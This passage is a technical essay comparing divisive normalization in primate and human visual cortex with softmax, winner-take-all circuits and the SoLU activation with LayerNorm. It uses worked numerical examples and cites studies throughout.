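$$r = \gamma\,\frac{c_t^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + c_t^{\,n} + c_m^{\,n}}$$

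Here $c_t$ is the contrast of the preferred grating and $c_m$ is the contrast of the mask. In the running example, a 40% mask lowers the response to a 20% preferred grating from 25 to about 8, but lowers the response to an 80% grating only from 47 to 38. The mask has the same effect as raising $\sigma$ from 20% to about 45%, so it matters most when the preferred grating has low contrast.

A mask oriented slightly closer to the neuron's preferred angle can excite the neuron when shown alone but suppress its response to the preferred grating when the two are shown together. Suppose $n$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 10%, and the mask contributes a fifth as much drive as the preferred grating at the same contrast. At 50% contrast, the mask alone raises the response from 0 to 10/60, or 0.17 of the maximum, and the preferred grating alone raises it to 50/60, or 0.83. Together they give 60/110, or 0.55, because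 the mask adds 10 to the numerator and 50 to the denominator.

In all of these cases, the neuron's preference for one angle enters the equation through the drive, before any division. Heeger (1993) attributed direction selectivity, a neuron's preference for one direction of motion, to the linear stage of the model, where inputs are weighted and summed. He attributed only the cell's nonlinear behaviour to squaring and normalization. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1997), in *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, likewise credit the linear model with explaining several basic properties of the cells, but note that it doesn't explain why responses become less sensitive and start sooner at high contrast. The argument from biology depends on competition helping to make neurons selective, but in the original normalization model, selectivity doesn't come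 from competition.

### A shared divisor leaves the ratios alone

If every neuron has the same denominator, the denominator cancels out of any comparison between two of them:

$$\frac{r_i}{r_j} = \left(\frac{D_i}{D_j}\right)^n$$

The ratio depends only on the two drives and the exponent. As an example, the table gives the responses of four neurons with drives of 4, 2, 1 and 1, with $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1. The last row gives population sparseness on the Treves-Rolls measure (lower is sparser).

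| Drive | Response, $n = 1$ | Response, $n = 2$ | Response, $n = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Sparseness | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

With $n = 1$, the denominator is 9 for every neuron, so the responses keep the ratio 4:2:1:1 and the sparseness measure stays at 0.73. With $n = 2$, the drives become 16, 4, 1 and 1, the denominator is 23, and the measure falls to 0.44.

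The squared drives 16, 4, 1 and 1 already score 0.44 before the division. A neuron can square its own drive without information about its neighbours, so the competitive part of the equation contributes nothing to this gain in sparseness. The value of $\sigma$ doesn't affect the gain either.

Division may still make a steep exponent practical. With $n = 4$, doubling a drive from 4 to 8 raises its fourth power from 256 to 4,096, and no neuron can fire over such a range. Dividing by the pool keeps the responses between 0 and $\gamma$, however large the drives are. On this view, the exponent sharpens the responses, and competition only keeps them within a range that neurons can produce.

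Whether normalization produces winner-take-all behaviour appears to depend on the relative strength of the inputs. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009) studied how a population of V1 neurons responds to two overlapping gratings. Both gratings contributed substantially to the population's response when their contrasts were similar, but the stronger one dominated when the contrasts differed. A model based on normalization captured the gradual change between the two.

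The conflict arises because the responses to two gratings shown together can be compared either with the responses to each grating alone or with the drives. Suppose $n$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 10%, and one group of neurons responds only to grating A and another only to grating B. A has 50% contrast and B has 10%. Alone, A gives its group a response of 50/60, or 0.83, and B gives its group 10/20, or 0.50. Together they give 50/70 and 10/70, or 0.71 and 0.14. Compared with the responses to each grating alone, the competition is strong, since B's group has lost most of its response and A's very little. Compared with the drives, there is no sharpening, since the ratio between the groups' responses is 5, the same as the ratio between the contrasts. B's group also still responds, whereas strict winner-take-all competition would silence it.

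The cancelling argument also assumes that nothing nonlinear happens after the division. Suppose each neuron fires only above a fixed threshold of 0.15, and its output is the amount by which it exceeds that threshold. The $n = 1$ responses then become about 0.29, 0.07, 0 and 0, and the sparseness measure falls to 0.37. The same threshold applied to the original drives of 4, 2, 1 and 1 would silence none of them, and the measure would be 0.70. The division therefore contributes to sparseness here, by pushing weak responses below the threshold. Cortical neurons do have a firing threshold, and physiologists often treat the exponent as a smooth approximation to it, so how much the division contributes depends partly on whether it acts before or after that threshold.

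### When neurons have different divisors

Sharing a denominator is an assumption, and one can relax it by giving each member of the pool its own weight for each neuron:

$$r_i = \gamma\,\frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j w_{ij}\,D_j^{\,n}}$$

The denominators no longer cancel, and the weights can make the population sparser or less sparse. Take the drives 4, 2, 1 and 1 again, with $n = 1$, and suppose that the first two neurons have similar preferences, as do the last two. If each neuron's pool contains only its own pair, the strong pair's drives are divided by 7 and the weak pair's by 3. The responses are 0.57, 0.29, 0.33 and 0.33, and the measure rises from 0.73 to 0.92. If each neuron's pool contains only the other pair, the strong pair's drives are divided by 3 and the weak pair's by 7, and the measure falls to 0.58.

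A pool of similar neurons evens out activity across groups, while a pool of dissimilar neurons increases the stronger group's lead. Tuned and blanket subtractive inhibition have the same trade-off. Unlike subtraction, though, division by a simple tuned pool doesn't increase the difference between near-duplicates, because two neurons in the same pair share a denominator.

A single neuron's selectivity depends on how its divisor changes from one stimulus to the next. Suppose a neuron has drives of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for four images. If the divisor is the same for all four, normalization leaves the neuron's lifetime sparseness at 0.73, where lower values mean greater selectivity. If the rest of the population responds weakly to the neuron's preferred image, so that the divisor is half as large for that image as for the others, the measure falls to 0.51. If the divisor is twice as large for the preferred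 image, the measure rises to 0.90.

Some of this normalization necessarily works against selectivity, because the neuron belongs to its own pool. If it is the only member and $\sigma = 1$, its responses to the four images are 4/5, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2, and the measure is 0.96. In a large pool, one neuron's contribution is negligible, and the effect on selectivity depends on whether the images it prefers also excite the other neurons.

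### Estimating the pool in monkeys

For most of the model's history, researchers assumed that all neurons with overlapping receptive fields (the regions of the visual field they respond to) contributed equally to the pool. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) instead estimated the weights of these contributions from data. They recorded 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaque monkeys that held their gaze fixed while viewing 7,250 greyscale images for 60 milliseconds each. A fifth of the images were photographs from a standard collection, and the rest were synthetic textures made from those photographs. Each image covered little more than the neurons' receptive fields.

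Burg and colleagues' model passes the image through 32 filters, sets negative outputs to zero, raises each output to a power, and divides it by a weighted sum of all 32 outputs. The predicted activity of each neuron is then a weighted sum of the results. Training on the recordings sets the filters, exponents and weights in the divisor together. They did not allow negative weights in the final sum, so any suppression in the predictions had to come from the division.

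They compared it with a version without division, a version whose pool weighted all filters equally, and a three-layer convolutional network, which was the best available predictor of these neurons but is hard to interpret. The scores below are percentages of the explainable variance, the part of the variation in a neuron's responses that depends on the image and not on noise between repeated viewings.

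| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| No division | 46.6% |
| Division, equal weights | 48.9% |
| Division, learned weights | 49.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 52.3% |

Division closes about half of the gap between the simplest model and the convolutional network. The improvement looks small, but division also changed how the model responds to overlapping patterns. Burg and colleagues showed the trained models each neuron's optimal striped patch with a perpendicular one on top. In the model with division, half of the neurons lost at least 10% of their response under some combination of contrasts. The model without division showed almost no such suppression. The convolutional network also learned the suppression, in fewer neurons, without a division step in its design.

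With the learned weights, filters whose preferred angles were within 45 degrees of each other contributed 1.5 times as much normalizing input as filters further apart, and those within 10 degrees contributed 2.3 times as much as those at nearly right angles. This agrees with Chettih and Harvey's results from stimulating single cells in mice.

The evidence for division is stronger than the evidence for a tuned pool. Division adds 3.0 points, of which 2.3 come with equal weights and only 0.7 from tuning them. Burg and colleagues tested the significance of the preference among similar filters, but their samples were ten versions of the model fitted to the same recordings from different starting values. The tests show that the fitting procedure reliably finds the pattern, but they give little evidence about whether it would recur in other animals. The pool also consists of filters inside a model,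 not recorded neurons.

Earlier studies with gratings had mostly found suppression that did not depend on the mask's angle, except in a minority of cells. Burg and colleagues recount that Carandini and colleagues tried an orientation-specific pool on their macaque data in 1997, but it improved the fit only slightly, and the experiment was not designed to test the question. The newer result may differ because it comes from natural images, or because most of the earlier studies used cats rather than monkeys.

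Most of the learned exponents were above 1, with a mean of 1.61. For the drives 4, 2, 1 and 1, an exponent of 1.61 with a shared pool lowers the measure from 0.73 to 0.53. Giving similar neurons 1.5 times the weight of dissimilar ones raises it only to 0.56. This calculation is crude, because the 1.5 that Burg and colleagues report is a ratio of average inputs, not weights, but it suggests that the tuning they found would undo little of the exponent's effect on sparseness.

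### Tuned surrounds in people

Burg and colleagues kept their images small to study normalization inside the receptive field. Stimuli in the surround, the region outside the receptive field, can also suppress a neuron, even when they cannot excite it. *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* (Fang, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) tested whether normalization from the surround is tuned to orientation. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In V1 and the next two visual areas, V2 and V3, patterns of curved lines produced about twice the response that patterns of straight parallel lines did. Electrodes on the surface of the human brain had recorded a similar difference, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of blood flow.

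A model with an untuned pool cannot reproduce this, because the two kinds of pattern have about the same total contrast and an untuned pool does not distinguish contrast at one angle from contrast spread over many. Fang and colleagues restricted the pool so that neurons at neighbouring points in the image normalized one another only if they had the same preferred angle, while neurons at the same point still did so whatever their preferences. Straight parallel lines then produce heavy suppression, because every point has neighbours at the same angle, and curved lines produce much less. With no more adjustable parameters than the untuned version, the tuned model predicted the twofold difference. It also predicted that responses to curved patterns rise more steeply with contrast, which Fang and colleagues had not built it to explain. On wider sets of 39 to 50 patterns, it accounted for 55% to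 77% of the variance, depending on the visual area and the data set.

A rival model divides by the standard deviation across orientation channels, which is large when one orientation dominates an image, instead of matching neighbours to neurons. It was slightly less accurate for the imaging data but fits some recordings from single macaque neurons better. In those recordings, suppression was greatest when the surround had the same orientation as the central stimulus, even if the neuron preferred a different one. Imaging averages over so many neurons that it can hardly distinguish the two models. In both, the divisor depends on the arrangement of the image as well as its total contrast.

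That dependence can make a neuron's selectivity more complicated and harder to state. A neuron that prefers vertical edges may respond strongly to a vertical piece of a curve but weakly to the same piece within a field of vertical stripes, because this kind of normalization reduces the response to repetition. Its weighted sum would still be selective for vertical edges, but someone looking only at its responses might conclude that it responds to vertical edges that differ from their surroundings.

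Anatomy offers some support for selective pools. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites a reconstruction of the connections of more than 1,300 neurons in mouse visual cortex to argue for revising the picture of uniform inhibition. In that reconstruction, inhibitory neurons fall into groups that contact particular types of excitatory cell at particular places on the cell. But an inhibitory neuron that contacts only one type could still receive input from cells with every preferred angle.

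### Mechanisms that could divide

The normalization equation describes how responses relate to stimuli, and several quite different mechanisms could produce that relation. *V1 Computational Theory*, a set of lecture slides on the model, lists six candidates, only some of which involve one cortical neuron inhibiting another. Other work, such as *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, connects the equation with theories of efficient representation and leaves the choice of mechanism open.

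Feedback among the neurons themselves is one possibility. Suppose all neurons multiply their drives by a common gain, and the gain falls as their total output $S$ rises:

$$r_i = D_i\,\frac{1 - S}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \sum_j r_j$$

Adding up the responses gives $S = (1 - S)\sum_j D_j/\sigma$, and solving for the gain gives

$$\frac{1 - S}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j}$$

so each response is $D_i/(\sigma + \sum_j D_j)$, which is the normalization equation with $n$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1. For the drives 4, 2, 1 and 1 with $\sigma = 1$, the total output settles at 8/9, the gain at 1/9, and the strongest neuron at 4/9, as in the table. This circuit is a form of lateral inhibition, since each neuron's output lowers the gain of all the others. It also takes time to settle. When a stimulus first appears, the outputs are still low and the gain is high, so the neurons respond with a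 burst before suppression catches up. In his 1993 paper Heeger derived how long such a burst should last, and found that it is short at high contrast and longer at low contrast.

A feedforward circuit could produce the same responses by pooling the inputs before they reach the cortical neurons, so that no neuron in V1 needs to affect any other. Cross-orientation suppression in V1 begins very quickly, doesn't weaken with prolonged stimulation, and depends little on the mask's angle, all of which are properties of cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1. Suppression from the surround begins later, weakens with prolonged stimulation, and is selective for angle, as V1 neurons are. The two kinds of suppression may therefore have separate causes, with feedback or lateral connections more likely to be involved in suppression from the surround.

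The best-known mechanism for division within a neuron is shunting inhibition. An inhibitory input can open channels in the cell's membrane that pass little current themselves but let other currents leak out. By Ohm's law, the change in voltage is the input current divided by the conductance, so a current of 10 units produces a change of 5 if the conductance is 2, and 2.5 if the conductance is 4. A leakier membrane also responds faster, which fits the observation that responses at high contrast are less sensitive and earlier. Direct measurements in V1 fit this mechanism less well. Conductance rises with contrast, but it also varies with the angle of the stimulus, and a divisor shared by neurons with different preferred angles should not vary with angle.

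Other mechanisms can produce suppression without inhibition. In synaptic depression, a connection transmits less per impulse when impulses arrive more often. If the mask and the preferred grating activate the same relay cells, the mask weakens the connections that carry the preferred grating's signal. This could account for cross-orientation suppression, but not for suppression from the surround, which arrives through different connections.

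Saturation in the relay cells, combined with the V1 neuron's threshold for firing, could have a similar effect. Suppose a neuron fires in proportion to how far its voltage rises above 8 units. A preferred grating brings the voltage to 10, so the response is 2. Adding a mask pushes the relay cells towards their limit, and the part of their signal that drives the neuron shrinks slightly. The voltage falls to 9, so a 10% drop in voltage halves the response. Background activity could also contribute, because V1 neurons often depend on random fluctuations in voltage to reach their threshold. Those fluctuations become smaller at high contrast, so the neurons respond less to the same input.

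Experimenters have tested the role of inhibition with drugs that block GABA-A receptors, which mediate much of the brain's fast inhibition. In mammalian V1, contrast saturation and cross-orientation suppression survived the blockade. In the fruit fly's antennal lobe, which relays smell signals, an equation of the same form describes how one odour suppresses the response to another, and a similar blockade greatly weakened this suppression. So lateral inhibition seems to produce normalization in the fly, while two of the effects that the model was designed to explain in V1 probably have another source. A good fit to cortical responses is therefore weak evidence that the neurons compete, and the photostimulation experiments in mice are much better evidence.

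Recent models nevertheless give inhibition a central role. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* models V1 and a higher visual area that send signals to each other, with local inhibitory populations carrying out the division in each area. It shows that such a circuit could work, but the drug experiments are still hard to reconcile with it as an explanation of cross-orientation suppression in V1.

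*Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* tries to explain why some neurons show much stronger normalization than others, which a single shared divisor would not predict. It mainly simulates two images side by side within the receptive fields of neurons in a higher visual area, although overlapping images gave qualitatively similar results. The paper acknowledges that the two arrangements may depend on different circuits in a real brain. It also cites recent work in mouse V1, where a surround at right angles to the central pattern increases a neuron's response. Interneurons that make VIP appear to cause this increase by inhibiting the somatostatin cells that would otherwise suppress the neuron. A normalization pool that only adds to the divisor cannot describe this effect.

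## From normalization to softmax and winner-take-all

The argument from biology holds only if softmax-like activation functions make artificial units compete as cortical neurons do. Divisive normalization is neuroscientists' most exact description of suppression in cortex, whichever mechanism produces it, so a simple test is to compare its equation with the softmax function.

### Two versions of one equation

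Softmax turns a list of drives into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$ is the temperature, which usually stays at 1. To turn the normalization equation into softmax, set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\sigma$ to 0, and use $e^{x_i}$ as the drive of neuron $i$:

$$r_i = \frac{(e^{x_i})^n}{0 + \sum_j (e^{x_j})^n} = \frac{e^{n x_i}}{\sum_j e^{n x_j}}$$

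This is softmax at a temperature of $1/n$, so raising the exponent lowers the temperature. *MatConvNet* (2014), which documents a toolbox for image-recognition networks, describes softmax as an exponential activation function combined with a normalization operator. *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* calls softmax "the mathematical operation of divisive normalization". That paper also suggests why a brain might use the exponential. If neurons add up evidence as logarithms of probabilities, exponentiating each total and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability of each option.

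The conversion also works in the other direction. Because $D^n = e^{n \ln D}$, the normalization equation with $\gamma = 1$ is

$$r_i = \frac{e^{n \ln D_i}}{e^{n \ln \sigma} + \sum_j e^{n \ln D_j}}$$

This is a softmax over the logarithms of the drives, with one extra term that has a fixed input of $\ln \sigma$ and no output. For drives of 4, 2, 1 and 1, with $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the four neurons' responses are 0.70, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.04, and the extra term accounts for the remaining 0.04.

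The silent competitor matters most when the input is weak. If all four drives fall to 0.1, it takes about 96% of the total and the neurons barely respond. An ordinary softmax has no such competitor, so its outputs always add up to 1, and four drives of zero produce four outputs of 0.25. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* gives $\sigma$ in V1 as about 0.1, where drives run from 0 to 1. This value is small, but it lets a V1 neuron stay nearly silent when visual input is very weak.

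### From sharing to a single winner

When $D_i$ is the larger drive, the ratio between two responses in the normalization equation, $(D_i/D_j)^n$, grows without limit as $n$ rises. The softmax ratio, $e^{(x_i - x_j)/T}$, does the same as $T$ falls towards zero. With drives of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest neuron's normalized response rises from 0.44 at $n = 1$ to 0.93 at $n = 4$ and above 0.99 at $n = 8$. The strongest softmax unit gets 0.55 at a temperature of 2, 0.81 at 1 and 0.98 at 0.5. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* treats the exponent as a setting that runs from linear normalization to winner-take-all. Neither rule fully reaches winner-take-all at a finite exponent or a temperature above zero, and two units tied for the strongest drive always respond equally.

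Varma (2026), in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition*, points out that the physiological evidence supports a power with an exponent of roughly 2 to 4, not an exponential. Exponentials appear in the literature mainly because they are convenient for fitting statistical models to recorded impulses. Raising a drive by 1% raises $D^n$ by about $n$% at any drive, but raises $e^x$ by about $x$%. Softmax at a temperature of 1 therefore behaves like squaring near a drive of 2, a fourth power near 4, and a tenth power near 10. How much the difference matters depends on the range of drives, and the two rules would be hard to distinguish in recordings over a narrow range.

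Varma also quotes Heeger's remark that "max pooling (also called softmax) can be approximated by normalization", and concludes that a cortical circuit could compute what a network's softmax output layer does. But max pooling returns only the largest of several inputs, while a softmax output layer assigns a probability to every option. The algebra above better supports Varma's conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that normalization produces winner-take-all behaviour in cortex. Doostani, Hossein-Zadeh and colleagues (2023), in *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex*, cite recordings from areas of monkey cortex that specialize in one category of object. A winner-take-all rule often described these areas' responses to several objects at once better than averaging did, and normalization predicted this. Doostani and colleagues also scanned 19 people who viewed superimposed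 houses and human bodies. But when people attended to neither, the normalization model's predictions were close to the average of the responses to each object alone.

One equation can give both results. If $n$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is negligible, a neuron's response to two objects is the average of its responses to each, weighted by how strongly each object drives the normalization pool. For a neuron that responds at 1 to a body and 0.2 to a house, the response to the pair is 0.6 if both drive the pool equally, and 0.92 if the body drives it nine times as strongly, as it might in an area full of neurons that prefer bodies. But the winner here is an object, and every neuron that prefers bodies may respond to it, so such results do not show that one neuron silences the others.

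### Spiking circuits that compute a softmax

Some models obtain a softmax from spiking neurons. In *Bayesian Computation Emerges in Generic Cortical Microcircuits through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Nessler, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2013) start from groups of pyramidal cells that inhibit one another through interneurons, which they regard as a common motif in the cortex. Neuroscientists call such a group a soft winner-take-all circuit, because the cells that lose the competition may still fire a little.

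Yu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Winner-Take-All as Basic Probabilistic Inference Unit of Neuronal Circuits*, give the mathematics for a group of excitatory neurons that share one inhibitory neuron. Each excitatory neuron fires at random, at an average rate of $\rho\, e^{u_i - \theta}$, where $u_i$ is its membrane voltage, $\theta$ is its threshold and $\rho$ sets the scale. The inhibitory neuron divides every rate by the same quantity $Q$:

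$$\rho_i = \frac{\rho\, e^{u_i - \theta}}{Q}, \qquad Q = \sum_j e^{u_j - \theta}$$

The threshold cancels, and each neuron's rate is $\rho$ times the softmax of the voltages.

The inhibitory neuron can divide the firing rates by subtracting $\ln Q$ from every voltage, because the exponential turns subtraction into division: $e^{u - \ln Q} = e^u/Q$. With voltages of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of zero, $Q$ is about 67.4 and $\ln Q$ is about 4.21. The voltages fall to −0.21, −2.21, −3.21 and −3.21, whose exponentials are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. In a neuron like this, subtractive inhibition at the membrane and divisive normalization of the firing rate are the same process.

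Yu and colleagues rely mainly on two assumptions. The first is that neurons follow an exponential firing rule. They cite evidence that this rule agrees well with real neurons, but Varma holds that exponentiation has no established biophysical basis. The second is the value of $Q$, which they define as the sum that makes the result a softmax instead of deriving it from the inhibitory neuron's behaviour. An interneuron that inhibits the whole group equally is again blanket inhibition, which the photostimulation experiments in mouse V1 don't favour.

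Softmax suits what Yu and colleagues want the circuit to do. Each circuit represents one variable, each of its neurons represents one possible value, and a neuron's firing rate is proportional to the probability of its value. In a simulation with three variables of five values each, the circuits' estimates closely matched an exact calculation. The values of one variable exclude each other, so their probabilities should compete. But the features in a layer of a language model are often compatible. A token can be a verb, in French, and inside a legal document, and a softmax over the layer makes the units for those three features reduce one another's activity.

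A stricter version of winner-take-all leaves exactly one neuron firing. Lynch, Musco and Parter (2019), in *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a network needs at least two inhibitory neurons to do this. When several output neurons fire, both inhibitory neurons respond, and their combined inhibition makes output neurons drop out at random. Once only one is left, a single inhibitory neuron keeps the others silent while the winner excites itself. The inputs in their model all fire at about the same rate, so chance decides the winner, and the population response is as sparse as possible even though no neuron becomes selective.

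### Competition with feedback

Softmax acts once on a set of drives, but cortical neurons also receive feedback from one another, and repeated rounds of mild competition can greatly amplify the differences between their responses. With $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 0$, one pass of normalization turns drives of 4 and 2 into responses with a ratio of 4. Feeding those responses back through the same rule gives a ratio of 16, and a third pass gives 256.

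The theorist Stephen Grossberg worked out how the result of feedback depends on the signals that neurons send each other. Grossberg (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, begins from a problem that any neuron faces. Weak inputs can disappear in noise, and strong ones can push a cell to its maximum, where it no longer distinguishes between them. Yet the useful information is often relative, such as the fraction of light that a surface reflects, which is the same in dim and bright conditions. His solution is a network in which each cell's own input $I_i$ excites it and the other cells' inputs inhibit it:

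$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -A x_i + (B - x_i)\, I_i - x_i \sum_{k \neq i} I_k$$

The activity $x_i$ decays at rate $A$ and cannot exceed $B$. When it stops changing, $x_i = B I_i/(A + \sum_k I_k)$, which is the normalization equation with an exponent of 1. Each cell preserves its share of the total input, however bright the scene.

Grossberg (1973), in *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks*, analysed what happens when the cells excite themselves and inhibit each other with feedback. In the simplest case, every cell sends a signal $f(x)$ that depends on its activity, and the original input has ended. Replacing $I$ with $f(x)$ in the equation above, and writing $X_i$ for cell $i$'s share of the total activity, gives

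$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = B X_i \Big( g(x_i) - \sum_k X_k\, g(x_k) \Big), \qquad g(x) = \frac{f(x)}{x}$$

The function $g$ is the signal a cell sends per unit of its activity. A cell's share grows if its $g$ is above the group's weighted average and shrinks if it is below. If the signal is proportional to activity, $g$ is the same for every cell and the pattern never changes. If the signal grows more slowly than activity, as a square root does, the weakest cells have the highest $g$, and the pattern flattens until all cells are equal.

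A signal that grows faster than activity has the opposite effect. Suppose the activities are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and each signal is the square of the activity, so $g(x) = x$. The weighted average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 2.75. Only the strongest cell's activity is above this average, so that cell gains while the other three lose. As it gains, the average rises towards its activity, and the others keep shrinking until one cell has all the remaining activity. In his later review, *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks*, Grossberg writes that he believes the 1973 paper was the first to prove this result.

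The review argues that none of these signals suits a brain that has to store patterns, because signals that grow in proportion to activity or more slowly amplify noise, and signals that grow faster keep only one cell active. Grossberg prefers a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is nearly flat for weak activity, then rises steeply, then levels off. A network with sigmoid signals suppresses activity that starts below a "quenching threshold", and sharpens and stores the pattern above it. A change in the animal's arousal could move this threshold and so change which parts of the pattern are stored.

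Feedback therefore makes it harder to match an activation function to cortex by its exponent. A single pass of normalization with $n = 2$ leaves the strongest of four neurons with 0.70 and the others still active. The same squaring, used as a feedback signal in Grossberg's network, eventually leaves only one active. Softmax in a network layer is a single pass, so it could produce weaker or stronger competition than a recurrent circuit does, depending on the softmax temperature and how long the circuit runs.

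### Doubling the drives and adding to them

Softmax and normalization respond differently when all the drives change together. In the table, softmax has a temperature of 1, and normalization has $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| Drives | Softmax | Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.70, 0.17, 0.04, 0.04 |
| Doubled: 8, 4, 2, 2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.72, 0.18, 0.04, 0.04 |
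| Plus 4: 8, 6, 5, 5 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.42, 0.24, 0.17, 0.17 |

Normalization depends on the ratios between drives, so doubling them all changes almost nothing. The small change from 0.70 to 0.72 comes from $\sigma$. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes normalization as discarding the magnitude of contrast and keeping the relative contrast across neurons. A high-contrast photograph therefore produces nearly the same pattern of activity as a fainter copy. Adding 4 to every drive, however, brings the ratios closer to 1 and flattens the pattern. The rule only makes sense if a drive of zero means that the neuron's preferred feature is absent.

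Softmax depends on the differences between drives. Adding 4 to all of them multiplies numerator and denominator by $e^4$, which cancels, so a network could raise every unit's learned constant by the same amount without changing the softmax. Doubling the drives is equivalent to halving the temperature and makes the competition much stronger.

This differs from V1, where a neuron's tuning curve grows taller with contrast but keeps its shape. If a softmax unit's drives grew in proportion to contrast, its curve would become narrower, because a stronger input would sharpen the competition between units. The unit might then appear more selective on some inputs than on others for reasons unrelated to the feature it represents.

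It also means that training controls how strongly softmax units compete. If the network learns weights a tenth as large, the drives become 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and softmax gives 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.22, so the units barely compete. Larger weights would bring the layer close to winner-take-all. In the normalization equation, by contrast, the exponent fixes how sharp the competition is, and larger weights can't change it much once the drives are well above $\sigma$. A softmax layer therefore lets the network learn strong competition but doesn't force it to.

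Top-k activation functions implement hard competition by keeping the $k$ largest drives in a layer and setting the rest to zero. Doubling every drive or adding 4 to each does not change which units are kept.

### The SoLU formula

The usual activation function GeLU is approximately $x$ times sigmoid$(1.7x)$, where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the unit's own drive. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the softmax, which extends it from two options to many:

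$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

For drives of (4, 1, 4, 1), the two strong units each get a softmax share of about 0.48 and the two weak ones about 0.02. Multiplying by the drives gives (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), which Elhage and colleagues round to (2, 0, 2, 0). For (1, 1, 1, 1), every share and every output is a quarter. A single strong drive is reduced only slightly, with (4, 0, 0, 0) becoming (3.79, 0, 0, 0).

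For the running example of drives 4, 2, 1 and 1, SoLU outputs 3.24, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.04. The Treves-Rolls measure, which is lower for sparser responses, is 0.73 for the drives and 0.30 for the SoLU outputs. It is 0.37 for softmax alone and 0.44 for normalization with $n = 2$.

A unit needs a stronger drive to win in a large layer than in these small examples. With 3,000 units, one at a drive of 4 and the rest at zero, the strong unit's softmax share is 54.6/(54.6 + 2,999), or about 0.018, and its output is 0.07. It needs a drive of about 8 to get a share of one half. In the larger SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues split each layer into blocks and ran the softmax within each block, so that each processor could handle its own units. In informal experiments, the split made little difference. Which units compete in those models therefore depends on how the work is divided between processors,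 an arrangement with no obvious counterpart in cortex.

SoLU outputs can also be negative, unlike firing rates. Drives of (1, −1, 0, 0) give outputs of about (0.53, −0.07, 0, 0). If all the drives are negative, the unit with the highest drive can have the most negative output, since it receives the largest share. For example, drives of (−1, −2, −3, −3) give outputs of about (−0.61, −0.45, −0.25, −0.25). The normalization model avoids this by first setting negative drives to zero. In SoLU, the next matrix still multiplies a negative output, so the unit contributes the reverse of what it would contribute if its output were positive.

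### What LayerNorm cancels

SoLU by itself cost the models performance, so Elhage and colleagues placed a LayerNorm after it. LayerNorm rescales a vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(v)_i = \frac{v_i - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{sd}(v)}$$

*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) notes that this differs from divisive normalization, which divides by the pooled input without subtracting anything. It also notes that computing a standard deviation may not be biologically plausible for neurons.

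Let $S = \sum_j e^{x_j}$ be the softmax denominator, and let $v_i = x_i e^{x_i}$, so that each SoLU output is $v_i/S$. Every unit in the layer has the same $S$. Dividing a whole vector by a positive number divides its mean and its standard deviation by that number too:

$$\text{LN}(v/S)_i = \frac{v_i/S - \text{mean}(v)/S}{\text{sd}(v)/S} = \frac{v_i - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{sd}(v)} = \text{LN}(v)_i$$

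Therefore

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\, e^{x})$$

For drives of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the vector $v$ is (218.4, 14.8, 2.7, 2.7) and $S$ is 67.4. LayerNorm maps both $v$ and $v/S$ to about (1.73, −0.49, −0.62, −0.62).

In SoLU, one unit's drive affects another's output only through the softmax denominator, and a LayerNorm after SoLU cancels the denominator's effect on what the network computes. What remains is $x e^x$, which each unit can apply without information about the others. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train a model with this exponential function and switch to SoLU afterwards, with no difference except numerical rounding. This is a stronger form of the shared-divisor result from cortex. A shared divisor changes the overall scale of the responses but not the ratios between them, and LayerNorm then removes the overall scale.

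The LayerNorm does make the units depend on one another. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so a very active unit lowers the others' outputs. But it would do this after GeLU too. SoLU differs in the steepness of $x e^x$, which turns drives of 4 and 2 into values with a ratio of about 15. As in the V1 equation, the sharpening comes from the nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately.

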